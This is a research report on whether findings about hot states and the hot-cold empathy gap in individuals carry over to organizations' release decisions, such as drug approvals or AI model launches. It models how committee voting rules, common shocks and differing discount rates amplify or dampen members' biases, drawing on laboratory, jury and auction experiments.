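# Do Findings About People in Hot States Apply to Organizations' Release Decisions?

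## What a hot state is, and what it would take for a company to have one

A hot state is a temporary condition, such as fear, anger, craving or excitement, that changes what a person wants or pays attention to. A cold state is the absence of one. Psychologists and economists study the difference mostly by asking people to make or predict choices while they are hungry, tired, frightened or craving a cigarette. People choose differently in a hot state, and people in one state are poor at guessing what they will want in the other.

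Almost all of this work concerns individuals deciding for themselves. But organizations also make many important decisions, such as whether to approve a drug, launch a space shuttle or put an AI model on sale. This report calls these release decisions, meaning an organization's decision to launch, approve, publish or deploy something, or to hold it back. Committees, checklists and layers of sign-off stand between the feelings of those involved and the final decision. These layers may filter the feelings out, pass them through or make them worse.

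### Visceral factors

The standard account of hot states comes from George Loewenstein, a professor of economics and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Out of Control* (1996), he uses "visceral factor" for anything that produces a hot state, such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods, emotions or drug craving. A visceral factor feels good or, more often, bad in itself, and it also changes how attractive other things are. Pain, for example, makes painkillers more appealing.

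Visceral factors come and go with circumstances without changing a person's dispositions, whereas tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the change lasts. A company that has grown steadily more tolerant of risk over ten years is therefore not in a hot state, though it may have a serious problem.

How a hot state affects behavior depends on its intensity. Someone who is slightly sleepy sensibly leaves work early, and someone who expects to be very sleepy tomorrow puts the alarm clock across the room. Extreme sleepiness leaves no room for a decision, since nobody decides to fall asleep at the wheel. As a hot state intensifies, attention narrows to whatever would relieve it, to the present, and to oneself. Loewenstein says the focus on the present is selective, so a hungry person becomes impatient for food but stays about as patient as before about money. If that carries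 over to organizations, a team desperate to ship would become careless about whatever stands between it and shipping, but not careless in general.

Loewenstein gives one example involving organizations. Unions and employers commonly agree to bargain round the clock as a strike deadline approaches, although the last sessions rarely produce new information. He suggests that both sides may want the exhaustion, because people concede more readily when settling lets them sleep. This conjecture has no data behind it, but if he is right, organizations sometimes put their own negotiators into a hot state on purpose.

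### The empathy gap

The hot-cold empathy gap is the failure of people in one state, hot or cold, to predict or understand their own or others' choices in the other. Calm people underestimate how much a hot state will influence them. People in a hot state underestimate how much it is influencing them, so they think their current wishes are more stable than they are.

Having been in a hot state before seems to help people surprisingly little in predicting what they will want in one. Loewenstein describes a study in which expectant mothers said whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority wanted to avoid it, but most of them changed their minds, all after labour had begun. This included women who had given birth before.

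The gap also distorts how people remember and explain behaviour. According to *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, people who are tired when asked attribute past behaviour mainly to things like tiredness, while rested people look for other reasons. This held for both their own behaviour and other people's, and it was hard to correct. Managers who explain a launch to an inquiry two years later are usually calm, so they probably emphasize their reasons and understate the part that fear or excitement played.

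### A formula for the gap

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the idea into a model. They start from the observation that people usually get the direction of a change in their tastes right and its size wrong. Someone with projection bias predicts future tastes as if they lay partway between the true future tastes and today's. In the simplest version:

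predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Utility is a number for how much the person values something. The parameter α (alpha) ranges from 0, where her predictions are correct, to 1, where she expects to want tomorrow exactly what she wants today.

Take a manager who must decide what an extra month of testing is worth. The figures here are invented. When calm, she values the month at 100. Under launch pressure she will value it at 20. With α = 0.5, the calm manager predicts that under pressure she will value it at

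0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60.

Now suppose the month of testing costs 40 in lost sales. She values it at 60, so she expects to go through with it and sees no need for a rule that would force her to. Later, under pressure, she values it at only 20, so she ships without it.

She makes the same error in reverse when she is under pressure. She predicts that her later, calm valuation of the month will be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20, which is again 60. If the month costs 70, she expects not to regret shipping, but once she is calm she will value the month at 100.

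The formula describes a bias in prediction, so it doesn't determine whether 100 or 20 is the right value. Pressure sometimes comes with real information, for example that a rival is about to launch or that patients are dying because they don't have the drug.

The model's application to shopping fits releases rather well. Loewenstein and colleagues consider a durable good, such as a tent, whose value to its buyer varies from day to day. On a good day the buyer overestimates how much she will enjoy it later, and on a bad day she underestimates. With a single chance to buy, mistakes in either direction are equally likely. With many chances, and with returning the tent harder than buying it, the mistakes stop cancelling out, because one good enough day leads her to buy and later bad days don't undo the purchase. Suppose the tent lasts 100 days, is worth 1 a day on average and costs 110, which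 makes it a bad buy. On a day when it feels worth 1.4, a buyer with α = 0.5 puts its total value at 120 and buys it.

A launch resembles buying a tent whenever a team can reconsider each week whether to release the product but cannot withdraw it afterwards. Ordinary mood swings would then push the team towards releasing things that should have waited, even without a crisis. This extrapolates from tent purchases and assumes that a team behaves like a single buyer, which is the point in question.

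The simple formula has limits that its inventors point out. It uses the same α for every kind of state, which implies that people are as bad at imagining thirst as at imagining cocaine addiction. It also makes the error equally strong in both directions. Finally, it leaves out people who know that they mispredict, such as a shopper who refuses on principle to buy food when hungry but still misjudges her appetite on any given evening. A company's written rules can serve the same purpose as the shopper's principle, and some people use this reasoning to justify precommitment by AI developers (fixing in advance what they will do later).

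### What the experiments found

Sayette and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, divided 98 smokers into three groups. *Trouble Quitting?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the procedure. The hot group went without smoking for 12 hours and then held a lit cigarette without smoking it. The cold group smoked until the session began. Members of both groups then named the smallest payment they would accept to delay a cigarette by five minutes at a second session, when everyone would be craving one. A comparison group attended only the second session.

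In the second session, the smokers could revise their price. Nearly half of the cold group asked for more than they had first named, compared with a quarter of the hot group. The smokers in that quarter were craving when they made their prediction and still set their price too low, or perhaps they just asked for more money when offered a second chance. So the empathy gap explains only the difference between the groups, roughly one cold smoker in four.

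Hunger allows a test in both directions. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers in Amsterdam to pick a snack that they would receive a week later. Some chose when they were probably hungry, late in the afternoon, and others just after lunch. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times. These are the shares who picked something unhealthy:

| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
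|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If the workers whose present and future states match, at 78 and 26 per cent, show what people in each state really want, the true difference is 52 points. Full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon allowed for 30 of those points, and hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full allowed for 36. Both groups adjusted in the right direction, but not by enough. This puts α at about 0.4 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, though these estimates are crude because the percentages are shares of people, not utilities.

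In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) looked for the same mistake outside the laboratory, in orders for cold-weather clothing. A customer who orders a coat on a freezing day, and uses that day to judge how much she will wear it, is likely to be disappointed and return it. Ordering in the cold should not make a customer who predicts well more likely to return a coat. If anything, it should make her less likely to, since cold days tend to be followed by more cold days. The researchers estimated that a temperature 30°F lower on the order date raised the probability of a return by 3.95 per cent. Using a structural model, they estimated α at about one half, the value in the manager's example.

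The catalogue result comes from purchases made with real money, but its cause is unclear. A returned coat doesn't show whether the customer misjudged her own tastes or the coming winter. Weather may also simply draw attention to certain products. Bonan and colleagues (2024) favour this explanation for their finding that customers of an Italian online retailer bought more air conditioners and fewer dryers on hotter days.

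People make the same error about each other. Loewenstein and colleagues report an experiment in which students who owned a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while students without one would pay $1.85. Each side was rewarded for guessing the other's price accurately. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, so both guesses moved only a little over halfway from the guessers' own price to the true one. *Failures in Forecasting (2024)* reports a similar error with tiredness. Workers said how much more of a tedious task they were willing to do, some while fresh and some after a long stretch. A separate group, who also worked on the task, then guessed the workers' answers. Their own tiredness at the time affected their guesses, even though the workers' condition was plainly different. The results hinted that people misjudge others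 more than they misjudge their own future selves. The same error could arise in a company, where the person who writes the launch policy is often not the person who will be up at three in the morning before the launch.

It seems reasonable to trust the direction of these results but to expect the true effects to be smaller than reported. Nobody seems to have repeated the smoking experiment with essentially the same design. The wider pattern has some support, because it also appears in studies of hunger, tiredness, ownership and the weather that used quite different methods. However, Loewenstein is an author of much of the early work, and large projects that retested findings in social psychology have reproduced only about 30 to 50 per cent of them, with effects about half the original size. Those projects did not set out to test the empathy gap.

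### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"People are biased in hot states" can mean that judgment changes in a hot state, or that calm people fail to foresee the change. Loewenstein lists these as separate propositions and calls all his propositions tentative. Judgment can change even when the person foresees it. If the manager knows that she will value the testing at 20 under pressure, her α is zero, but her judgment still changes. If she dislikes that prospect, she can ask for a rule today.

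The two claims also need different evidence. To show that judgment changed, we only need to compare decisions made in the hot state with similar decisions made outside it. To show a failure of foresight, we need a prediction that someone recorded while calm. The smokers recorded theirs because experimenters asked them to. Companies forecast sales and delivery dates, but they seldom write down how much risk they expect to tolerate in the week before a launch. Their records will therefore usually provide evidence about changes in judgment but not about foresight.

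### From a person to a company

A company cannot feel panic or craving, so "panicking company" has to be shorthand for people in a hot state whose judgments reach the company's decision. Research on managers has not gone far in explaining how that happens. Cristofaro (2018), in *The role of affect in management decisions*, reviewed 123 articles and noted that earlier reviews in psychology had covered only individual decisions, leaving out collective decisions and the passage from individual to group. Most of the examples Cristofaro tabulates are laboratory experiments at universities. In one, participants who feared failure judged a business opportunity less favorably. In another, participants in a good mood made financial decisions less accurately than those in a neutral or bad mood, so an unpleasant state does not always mean a worse decision.

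Whether individual feelings carry over to a group depends partly on their cause. If ten reviewers are each in a bad mood for private reasons, the moods may cancel out, but feelings probably won't cancel out if all ten reviewers have just watched a rival's launch. An event that shifts everyone's judgment the same way at once is called a common shock, and it is the most likely way for a company to develop something like a hot state.

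Five questions help to tell such a case from its lookalikes.

1. Was there a temporary state? Something has to have begun and ended. A permanent culture of haste does not qualify, and neither does a slow drift in what people accept.
2. Did the people who decided share it? Terrified engineers do not make for a hot decision if calm directors took it. It takes some evidence about the deciders themselves, beyond the fact that the times were frightening.
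3. Did the decision change with the state and revert when it passed? A bank that lends less after a scare and goes on lending less for ten years may have learned something. Where nobody can undo a release, the place to look is the next comparable decision.
4. What did procedure do to it? The organization inherits its members' bias if its decision shows the same bias as their separate judgments, dampens it if the decision shows a smaller one, and amplifies it if the decision shows a larger one (the difference is the relative bias). Answering this requires some idea of what the members would have decided on their own.
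5. Would a calm decision-maker with the same incentives have chosen the same? A deadline brings penalties as well as stress. If a perfectly calm person would have shipped on the same day to avoid the penalty, the hot state explains nothing, however hot everybody felt.

The fifth question is probably the hardest to answer outside a laboratory. Sayette's hot and cold smokers all put a price on the same five-minute delay in smoking, but in a company, the event that frightens people usually also changes what they stand to lose.

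## How a voting rule changes the bias of a committee's members

Suppose a rival's launch makes each of five reviewers more willing to approve a release. The committee may become slightly or much more willing to approve it, depending on where the reviewers' opinions started and how the committee combines them into one decision.

Experiments that give the same task to individuals and to groups can show how groups change their members' bias. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, searched for such studies and found fewer than 30, covering 15 kinds of bias. Seven of the 15 had been tested in only one study. Groups most often amplified their members' bias, but many dampened or reproduced it, and the results conflicted even within a single kind. For example, people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. One experiment found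 that groups were more prone to this than individuals, and another found the opposite.

Some of the dampening may also have been a statistical artefact. Twelve jurors give twelve individual judgments but only one verdict, so a study has much less power to detect bias in juries than in jurors. If the study misses a bias that juries still have, discussion will seem to have removed it.

Kerr and his co-authors concluded that the studies showed no general pattern. They then used a 1973 model by the psychologist James Davis to predict when a group would be more biased than its members.

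### From five opinions to one decision

The model starts with the members' separate judgments, written p. In a yes-or-no decision, p gives the chances that a member favours each answer. If each reviewer has a 0.4 chance of favouring release before the meeting and a 0.6 chance of opposing it, p = (0.4, 0.6).

Five reviewers can split in six ways, from five in favour to none. The distribution of these initial splits is π (pi). If the reviewers form their views separately, the chance that exactly k of them favour release is

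π(k) = [5! / (k! × (5 − k)!)] × 0.4^k × 0.6^(5 − k)

For three in favour, this gives 10 × 0.064 × 0.36, or about 0.23.

The social decision scheme, D, is a table giving the probability of each final decision for each initial split of the members' opinions. It reflects the formal rule and everything else that shapes the outcome, including argument, persuasion and deference. D can therefore differ a lot from what the formal rule alone would produce. Many juries must reach unanimity, for instance, but the side that starts with two thirds of the jurors nearly always wins.

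The distribution of group decisions is then

P = πD

In words, multiply the chance of each split by the chance that this split leads to release, and add up the results.

Bias is the difference between the results of the calculation for calm members and for members under pressure. Between the two, a single member's chance of favouring release changes by b, and the committee's chance of releasing changes by B. The relative bias, B − b, is positive if the committee amplified its members' bias and negative if it dampened it.

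### Four schemes

Kerr and colleagues worked through four kinds of D.

Under proportionality, a faction's chance of winning equals its share of the members, so two supporters out of five win 40 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no research in which real groups strictly followed this scheme. It is still a useful baseline because it gives the committee exactly the same bias as its members.

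Under a majority scheme, the side that starts with more members wins. This scheme and its close relatives, such as a two-thirds majority, have the widest support in experiments. They fit the behavior of juries, groups choosing between bets and groups discussing their attitudes. In these tasks, nobody can prove an answer right, so people treat agreement as the best available evidence. Many release decisions are probably like this.

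Under equiprobability, every option with at least one supporter has the same chance of being chosen, however many supporters it has. Experimenters have found this pattern in a few unusual tasks where groups had to guess which of several events would come next. It may also appear when members care little about the outcome or a great deal about harmony. In one experiment, larger factions lost some of their advantage as the issue became less important.

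An asymmetric rule favours one side, so that side needs few advocates. It fits problems with a demonstrable answer, such as simple mathematics, where one person who has the solution can convince everyone else. But the group judges what has been demonstrated by standards its members share, and those standards can be wrong. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment with four-person groups on the conjunction error, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. When three members started with the right answer and one with the wrong one, the group ended up wrong 58 per cent of the time. A company will likewise need few advocates for delay if everyone accepts "when in doubt, wait", or for release if everyone accepts "we learn by shipping".

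A veto is an extreme asymmetric scheme because one opponent can stop a release. The table compares a veto with the other three schemes for a committee whose members each have a 0.4 chance of favouring release when calm and a 0.6 chance under pressure. All the figures for this committee are invented.

| Members in favour at first | Chance of this split, calm | Chance of this split, under pressure | Release under proportionality | Release under majority | Release under equiprobability | Release if anyone can veto |
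|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pressure raises the committee's chance of releasing from 0.40 to 0.60 under proportionality, from 0.32 to 0.68 under majority, from 0.47 to 0.53 under equiprobability, and from 0.01 to 0.08 with a veto. So with the same people under the same pressure, majority rule amplifies their bias, while equiprobability and a veto dampen it.

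### The same rule can dampen or amplify

It would be wrong to conclude that majorities amplify and vetoes dampen. Here are both rules again, each with two starting points.

| Rule | Each member's chance of voting yes | Committee's chance of releasing | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.009 → 0.058 | −0.05 |
| Majority | 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.32 → 0.68 | +0.17 |
| Any member can veto | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.0003 → 0.010 | −0.19 |
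| Any member can veto | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.08 → 0.59 | +0.21 |

A member's change of mind affects the outcome only when her vote is decisive. Under majority rule in a committee of five, this requires the other four to split two against two. That happens 37.5 per cent of the time when each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, but only about 5 per cent of the time when each has a 0.1 chance of voting yes. If every member's chance of voting yes rises slightly, the committee's chance of approval rises by more than that when each member's chance is between about 0.24 and 0.76, and by less outside that range. If every member has a veto, a switch from no to yes is decisive only when the other four already say yes. This almost never happens when members are sceptical, but happens about two times in three when each has a 0.9 chance of agreeing.

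Enlarging the committee usually strengthens whichever effect is present. If 11 members vote independently by majority rule and pressure raises each member's probability of voting for release from 0.4 to 0.6, the committee's probability of approving release rises from about 0.25 to 0.75.

These results suggest that pressure does the most damage to close decisions. A product that is obviously unfit for release will probably stay unreleased under majority rule even if everyone becomes a little more eager. But "dampened" describes the difference between probabilities, and for a rare disaster the ratio may matter more. In the table's first row, the pressure doubles each member's chance of voting yes and makes a release nearly seven times as likely. In the third row it makes a release 32 times as likely. Those releases remain rare, but a safety officer who had counted on a chance of three in ten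 thousand would still have reason to worry, even though the table counts the effect as dampened.

Whether a committee dampens or amplifies its members' bias also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company is always in a hurry, and each reviewer votes yes with probability 0.8 in normal times and 0.9 under pressure. A majority of five then releases 94 per cent of the time in normal times and 99 per cent under pressure, so the committee dampens the effect of pressure relative to normal times. But if an unhurried reviewer would vote yes with probability 0.5, the constant hurry raises each member's probability by 0.3 in normal times and the committee's by 0.44, so the committee amplifies the effect of the hurry. Studies of hot states compare hot decisions with cold ones, so a company that ships nearly everything will look unaffected by pressure.

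### When everyone moves at once

Kerr and colleagues point out that individual errors cancel out in a committee only when they are random, so this common defense of committees does not apply to a bias that the members share.

Majority rule can make a committee more or less accurate than its members. If each of five members is right 60 per cent of the time, and they judge separately, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If a shared bias leaves each of them right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single member. Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002), in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, tested how well groups pool information when their members reason badly about probabilities. Majority rule combined the members' information effectively on some problems but failed to reduce their bias on the hardest ones.

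A common shock is especially damaging to a veto rule because it makes every member less likely to use the veto at the same time. Suppose each of five reviewers can veto a release. Each normally votes yes with a chance of 0.2, but one decision in ten comes just after a rival's launch, when the chance is 0.9. Each reviewer votes yes only 27 per cent of the time on average, because most decisions are made without that pressure. If their votes were independent, all five would agree to release about once in 700 decisions. If the launch is the only thing linking their votes, they will agree about once in 17, and nearly all of those releases will come just after a rival's launch.

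Adding a sixth reviewer who has seen the same launch only lowers the chance of release in those moments from 0.59 to 0.53. Replacing one of the five with somebody the launch has not affected, who still votes yes with a chance of 0.2, lowers it to 0.13. So for a veto, having one holder who is unaffected by the shock matters more than the number of holders. An independent reviewer in another building helps little if she reads the same news and worries about the same share price.

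Members can also move together because they copy one another. If everyone adopts the leader's opinion, the committee is unanimous from the start, so under any of the four schemes it releases exactly as often as the leader favours release and has the leader's full bias. Kerr and colleagues note that a group which simply endorses the view of one randomly chosen member would follow proportionality. Partial copying can have the same effect under majority rule, where a chair with two loyal followers on a committee of five decides every outcome.

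### The jury test

Juries are a good test of the model because they make yes-or-no decisions and researchers have a fair idea of their D. A large initial majority usually wins; otherwise, the side favouring acquittal has an advantage. In one analysis that pooled several studies, juries that started evenly divided were about four times as likely to acquit as to convict.

Most of the older studies found that deliberation strengthens the influence of things jurors are supposed to ignore, such as a defendant's looks. In one clear exception, a 1978 study by Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller, mock jurors were harsher on a defendant whose lawyer behaved obnoxiously than on one facing an obnoxious prosecutor, but this difference disappeared after they deliberated. Kaplan proposed that jurors know they should ignore such things, so they mostly discuss the evidence, which crowds out the bias.

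Kerr and colleagues offered another explanation. Kaplan and Miller had made the case against the defendant either strong or weak, so most jurors were either very likely or very unlikely to convict, and majority rule shrinks differences at those extremes. On this account, a bias that raises a juror's chance of convicting from 5 to 15 per cent should affect juries less than individual jurors, while one that raises it from 45 to 55 per cent should affect juries more.

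*Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan, 1999) tested this with mock juries, using prejudicial pretrial publicity as the source of bias. One version of the legal case had a moderate conviction rate and the other had an extreme one. The publicity biased juries more than individual jurors in the moderate version, and less in the extreme version. This result is fairly impressive because the model had predicted a reversal in advance, while the competing explanation gave no reason to expect one. Still, it is only one experiment, and mock jurors have less at stake than real jurors or the people who approve a product.

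Later work on publicity only partly fits the model. Ruva and Coy (2020), in a study summarized in Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, put 495 mock jurors on 96 juries. Some jurors had read stories that hurt the prosecution, some had read stories that hurt the defendant, and others had read neither. Deliberation could increase the bias when all of a jury's members had read publicity. On mixed juries, the bias spread from jurors who had read anti-prosecution stories to jurors who had read nothing. The advice to add one unaffected reviewer therefore works only if she remains unaffected after talking to the others.

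University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt* describes press coverage as more likely to move jurors towards acquittal than towards conviction. A scheme that leans towards acquittal would produce something like this, since a push towards acquittal would meet less resistance than a push towards conviction. If release committees work the same way, a company that leans towards launching will be more vulnerable to excitement than to fear.

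### When pressure changes the discussion

So far D has stayed the same while opinions changed, but pressure may also change how a group handles a given split. Kerr and colleagues found hints of this in two earlier jury experiments. In one, all four of the juries that started evenly divided over a physically attractive defendant acquitted, compared with three of the ten that started evenly divided over an unattractive one. In the other, evenly divided juries that had seen emotional publicity convicted six times and acquitted four times, while those that had seen less emotional publicity acquitted twice and never convicted. The rest could not agree. These samples are far too small to settle the question, but the possibility matters a lot for release decisions.

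If each member's private chance of favouring release stays at 0.6, the committee with a veto normally releases 8 per cent of the time. If a lone objector always gives in to the other four in the week before a launch, the chance of release rises to 34 per cent. Nobody's initial opinion has changed, so a survey of the members before the meeting would find no bias.

### A bias that no member has

A group can show a bias even when none of its members is biased and pressure changes neither their opinions nor their discussion. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv demonstrated this for choices between sooner and later rewards in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011). Their example is a couple, Constantine and Patience, who discount the future at different rates. The committee example below uses the same construction with different figures.

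Suppose two members must choose between releasing a product now, which is worth 10 to each of them, and releasing a better version next period, which is worth 13.5 to each. One member has a discount factor of 0.5, so she values a benefit next period at half of the same benefit now, and a benefit two periods away at a quarter. The other has a discount factor of 0.9. They add their discounted values for each option, with equal weight, and choose the option with the larger total.

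- Release now: 10 + 10 = 20
- Release next period: 13.5 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 18.9

They release now. Suppose instead that they are planning ahead, and both dates are one period later.

- Release next period: 10 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 14
- Release the period after: 13.5 × (0.25 + 0.81) = 14.31

Now they prefer to wait, although neither member's preference has changed. The impatient one prefers the early release in both cases, because half of 13.5 is less than 10, and the patient one prefers the later release in both cases. Their joint choice changes because they contribute equally to the total in choices about today, but the impatient member values distant benefits so little that the patient one dominates plans about the future.

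If the committee plans this way and then decides again when the date arrives, it will plan to wait but then release immediately. This happens without anyone being excited or mispredicting her own tastes the way people with projection bias do. To an outsider, it would still look like the effect of a hot state, because the committee abandons a sensible plan at the last moment.

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, show that adding up the utilities of people with different discount factors always produces a present bias, meaning extra weight on immediate rewards. They also asked experimental subjects to act as "social planners" and choose for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. Each planner chose alone, so the experiment doesn't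 show what happens when the people affected debate the choice themselves.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the published version of the earlier paper, goes beyond adding up utilities. When members discount differently, any method of combining their utilities must be inconsistent over time if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one member a dictator. A majority vote between just two release dates would not reverse, because each member votes the same way however far off the dates are. With more options, votes can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the outcome may then depend on the order of the votes.

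Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that a group doesn't have to be inconsistent. It can carry out its plans if it gives up time invariance, the requirement that its preferences look the same from every date. In the example, the committee would keep using the weights from the day it made the plan. On the release date, the impatient member's view would count for 0.5 and the patient member's for 0.9, so they would wait as planned. The objection seems right, but after ten periods the patient member would have more than 350 times the weight of the impatient one. A committee that gives its members an equal say at every meeting cannot follow this rule unless it binds itself in advance.

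These results make last-minute reversals harder to interpret. *Decreasing impatience* (2021) shows that combining the preferences of people who each discount at a constant rate can produce any pattern in which impatience declines with delay. So if a company planned to wait and then shipped, its managers may have been frightened or excited, or they may have been calm and disagreed about waiting all along. Minutes recording what each manager wanted at each meeting could help distinguish these cases, because in the second, no manager's preference would have changed with the reversal.

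## Laboratory groups and individuals given the same decisions

Company records rarely show what each manager would have decided alone. Experimenters can find out by giving individuals and groups the same decision, with the same information and the same reward per person. Any difference between the groups' choices and the individuals' cannot be due to the stakes.

Nearly all of these experiments use calm participants, though. They show how deciding in a group affects bias in general, but applying the results to fear or excitement is extrapolation.

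### Groups as biased as their members

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that may push governments towards conflict. One is risk seeking over losses. Many people would take a certain £500 over a coin flip for £1,000, yet would flip a coin between losing £1,000 and losing nothing rather than accept a certain loss of £500. A government losing a war may escalate for this reason. The experiments also tested the intentionality bias, a tendency to assume that others meant the harm they caused, and reactive devaluation, a tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it.

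These biases could all affect a release decision. A team that is behind schedule may gamble on skipping a test. Its managers may read a rival's launch as a deliberate attack, or dismiss a sensible plan for joint testing because the rival suggested it.

The groups were just as biased as individuals. Some had a hierarchy and others were flat, but neither structure significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones and slightly more prone to disagreement.

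This is probably the best evidence that groups inherit their members' biases, because experiments this large are less likely than the older studies to miss a bias that groups still have. It is also evidence against the idea that a company can remove a shared bias by appointing a chair or mixing people's backgrounds. But it doesn't prove that groups simply reproduce their members' biases, since the amplifying and dampening effects of majority rule could roughly cancel out over a set of decisions.

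### Where groups reason better

Economists tend to be more optimistic about groups. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed experiments and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts, and are less influenced by biases. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher reached much the same conclusion in a review published the same year.

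The disagreement with Kertzer and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the tasks differ. Many of the economists' games have a best move that one member can demonstrate to the others, but nobody can demonstrate that a loss is worth accepting or that an opponent's offer is fair. Release decisions contain both kinds of problem. A committee may be better than its individual members at spotting an error in a failure-rate calculation, but no better at deciding what failure rate to tolerate.

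"Better" in the review's title also means better at pursuing one's own interest, which can leave everyone worse off. In the centipede game, two sides take turns either passing on a growing pot of money or stopping and taking the larger share. Both gain if they keep passing for a while, but the game-theoretic solution is to stop at once. Sutter, Kocher and Strauß (2007), in *Individuals and teams in UMTS-license auctions*, describe an experiment in which teams stopped considerably earlier than individuals, mainly because they expected the other team to stop early too. If two companies would both benefit from delaying their launches, their committees might find it harder to trust each other than two individuals would, and the companies could race to launch even if nobody was in a hot state.

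Whether groups take more risks than individuals seems to depend on the task and on how the group decides. *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups* (Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton, 2015) reviews the evidence. In one widely used investment task, groups that had to reach a consensus took more risk than individuals. When the task was to choose between safer and riskier lotteries, one set of researchers found that groups were more cautious than individuals, another found that they were closer to risk-neutral, and a third found no difference.

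Bougheas and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how readily people converge when they talk. Each participant privately saw a clue about whether an investment would pay off, then joined a group of three. In one version 84 people could chat freely, and in the other 96 people could only report their clues. Everyone then named an amount, out of £10, to invest for the group, and the computer carried out one randomly chosen member's choice. Nobody earned anything by agreeing, yet most of those who had chatted named the same amount as the rest of their group. When they chose again for themselves alone, with the same information, only about half stuck to that amount. Consensus was considerably rarer without the chat. A committee's unanimity is therefore weak evidence that each member would have decided the same way alone.

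### Bidding against rivals

Auctions recreate some of the pressure of a product race, since each bidder must decide whether to keep bidding while rivals remain. Around 2000, European governments auctioned licences for mobile phone networks, and companies typically formed teams to plan their bids. Sutter and colleagues ran a simplified version of the British auction with 160 people.

Four bidders competed for two licences. In ten markets each bidder was one person, and in another ten each was a team of three who sat together and had to agree on a bid. Every team member received what an individual would have earned from the same bids. Each market of individuals was paired with a market of teams that had identical values, and every market had 15 auctions.

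Each licence had a common value of between 1,000 and 1,500 points, which was adjusted up or down by as much as 100 points for each bidder. Bidders knew their own adjustment but had only an estimate of the common value, which could be wrong by up to 200 points in either direction. Bidders with the highest estimates tend to win, and the highest of four such estimates is on average 120 points too high. The winner can therefore pay more than the licence is worth, which is known as the winner's curse.

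Teams were slower to drop out. All four bidders stayed in for an average of 2.02 rounds when they were teams and 1.51 rounds when they were individuals. Whole auctions lasted 5.12 rounds with teams and 4.74 with individuals, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Teams paid significantly higher prices, made smaller profits and suffered the winner's curse more often. The extra competition didn't benefit the teams, but it did mean that the licences went more often to the bidders who valued them most.

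Karmeliuk and Kocher (2021), in *Teams and Individuals in Standard Auction Formats*, got a different result with 252 people and simpler auctions, in which each bidder knew what the prize was worth to them. In sealed-bid auctions where the winner paid their own bid, teams of three earned an average of 3.95 points per auction and individuals earned 1.91. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for reasoning ability and attitudes to risk. In auctions with rising prices, they found no difference between teams and individuals.

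Teams therefore don't overbid in every setting. Karmeliuk and Kocher suggest that teams reason better in simple settings but may do worse when a problem is complex or competition is intense. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. For instance, the teams that overbid sat together, while members of the other teams were strangers who typed to one another anonymously. A product launch looks more like the licence auction, because no company knows in advance what being first to market is worth.

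### Optimism about deadlines and fights

Groups can also fall into the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. In 2005 Roger Buehler, Deanna Messervey and Dale Griffin reported that groups who discussed a project predicted an earlier finish than their members had predicted separately, although the separate predictions were already too optimistic. Discussion seemed to draw attention to the ways the plan would succeed. This amplification of individual optimism matters for releases because an unrealistic date puts people under pressure as it approaches.

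Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, studied a different sort of optimism. They asked 368 students in Wuhan to choose, in each of 24 rounds, between a safe payment of 52 tokens per player and a contest for a prize of 200 tokens per player. In the contest, each side spent tokens on effort, and its chance of winning equalled its share of the total effort. If both sides spent the theoretically best amount, 50 tokens per player, each player could expect 100 − 50 = 50 tokens, slightly less than the safe payment. In practice the contest was much worse than the safe payment, because players spent 75 to 83 tokens on average, depending on the version of the game, and earned only 20 to 34.

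The researchers kept each person's expected gain the same whether the person fought alone or in a pair. These are the shares who chose to fight:

| Situation | Chose the contest |
|---|---|
| One person against another | 55% |
| Random pair against another | 56% |
| Pair against pair, with partners able to stay together | 63% |
| Pair against one person | 71% |
| One person against a pair | 42% |

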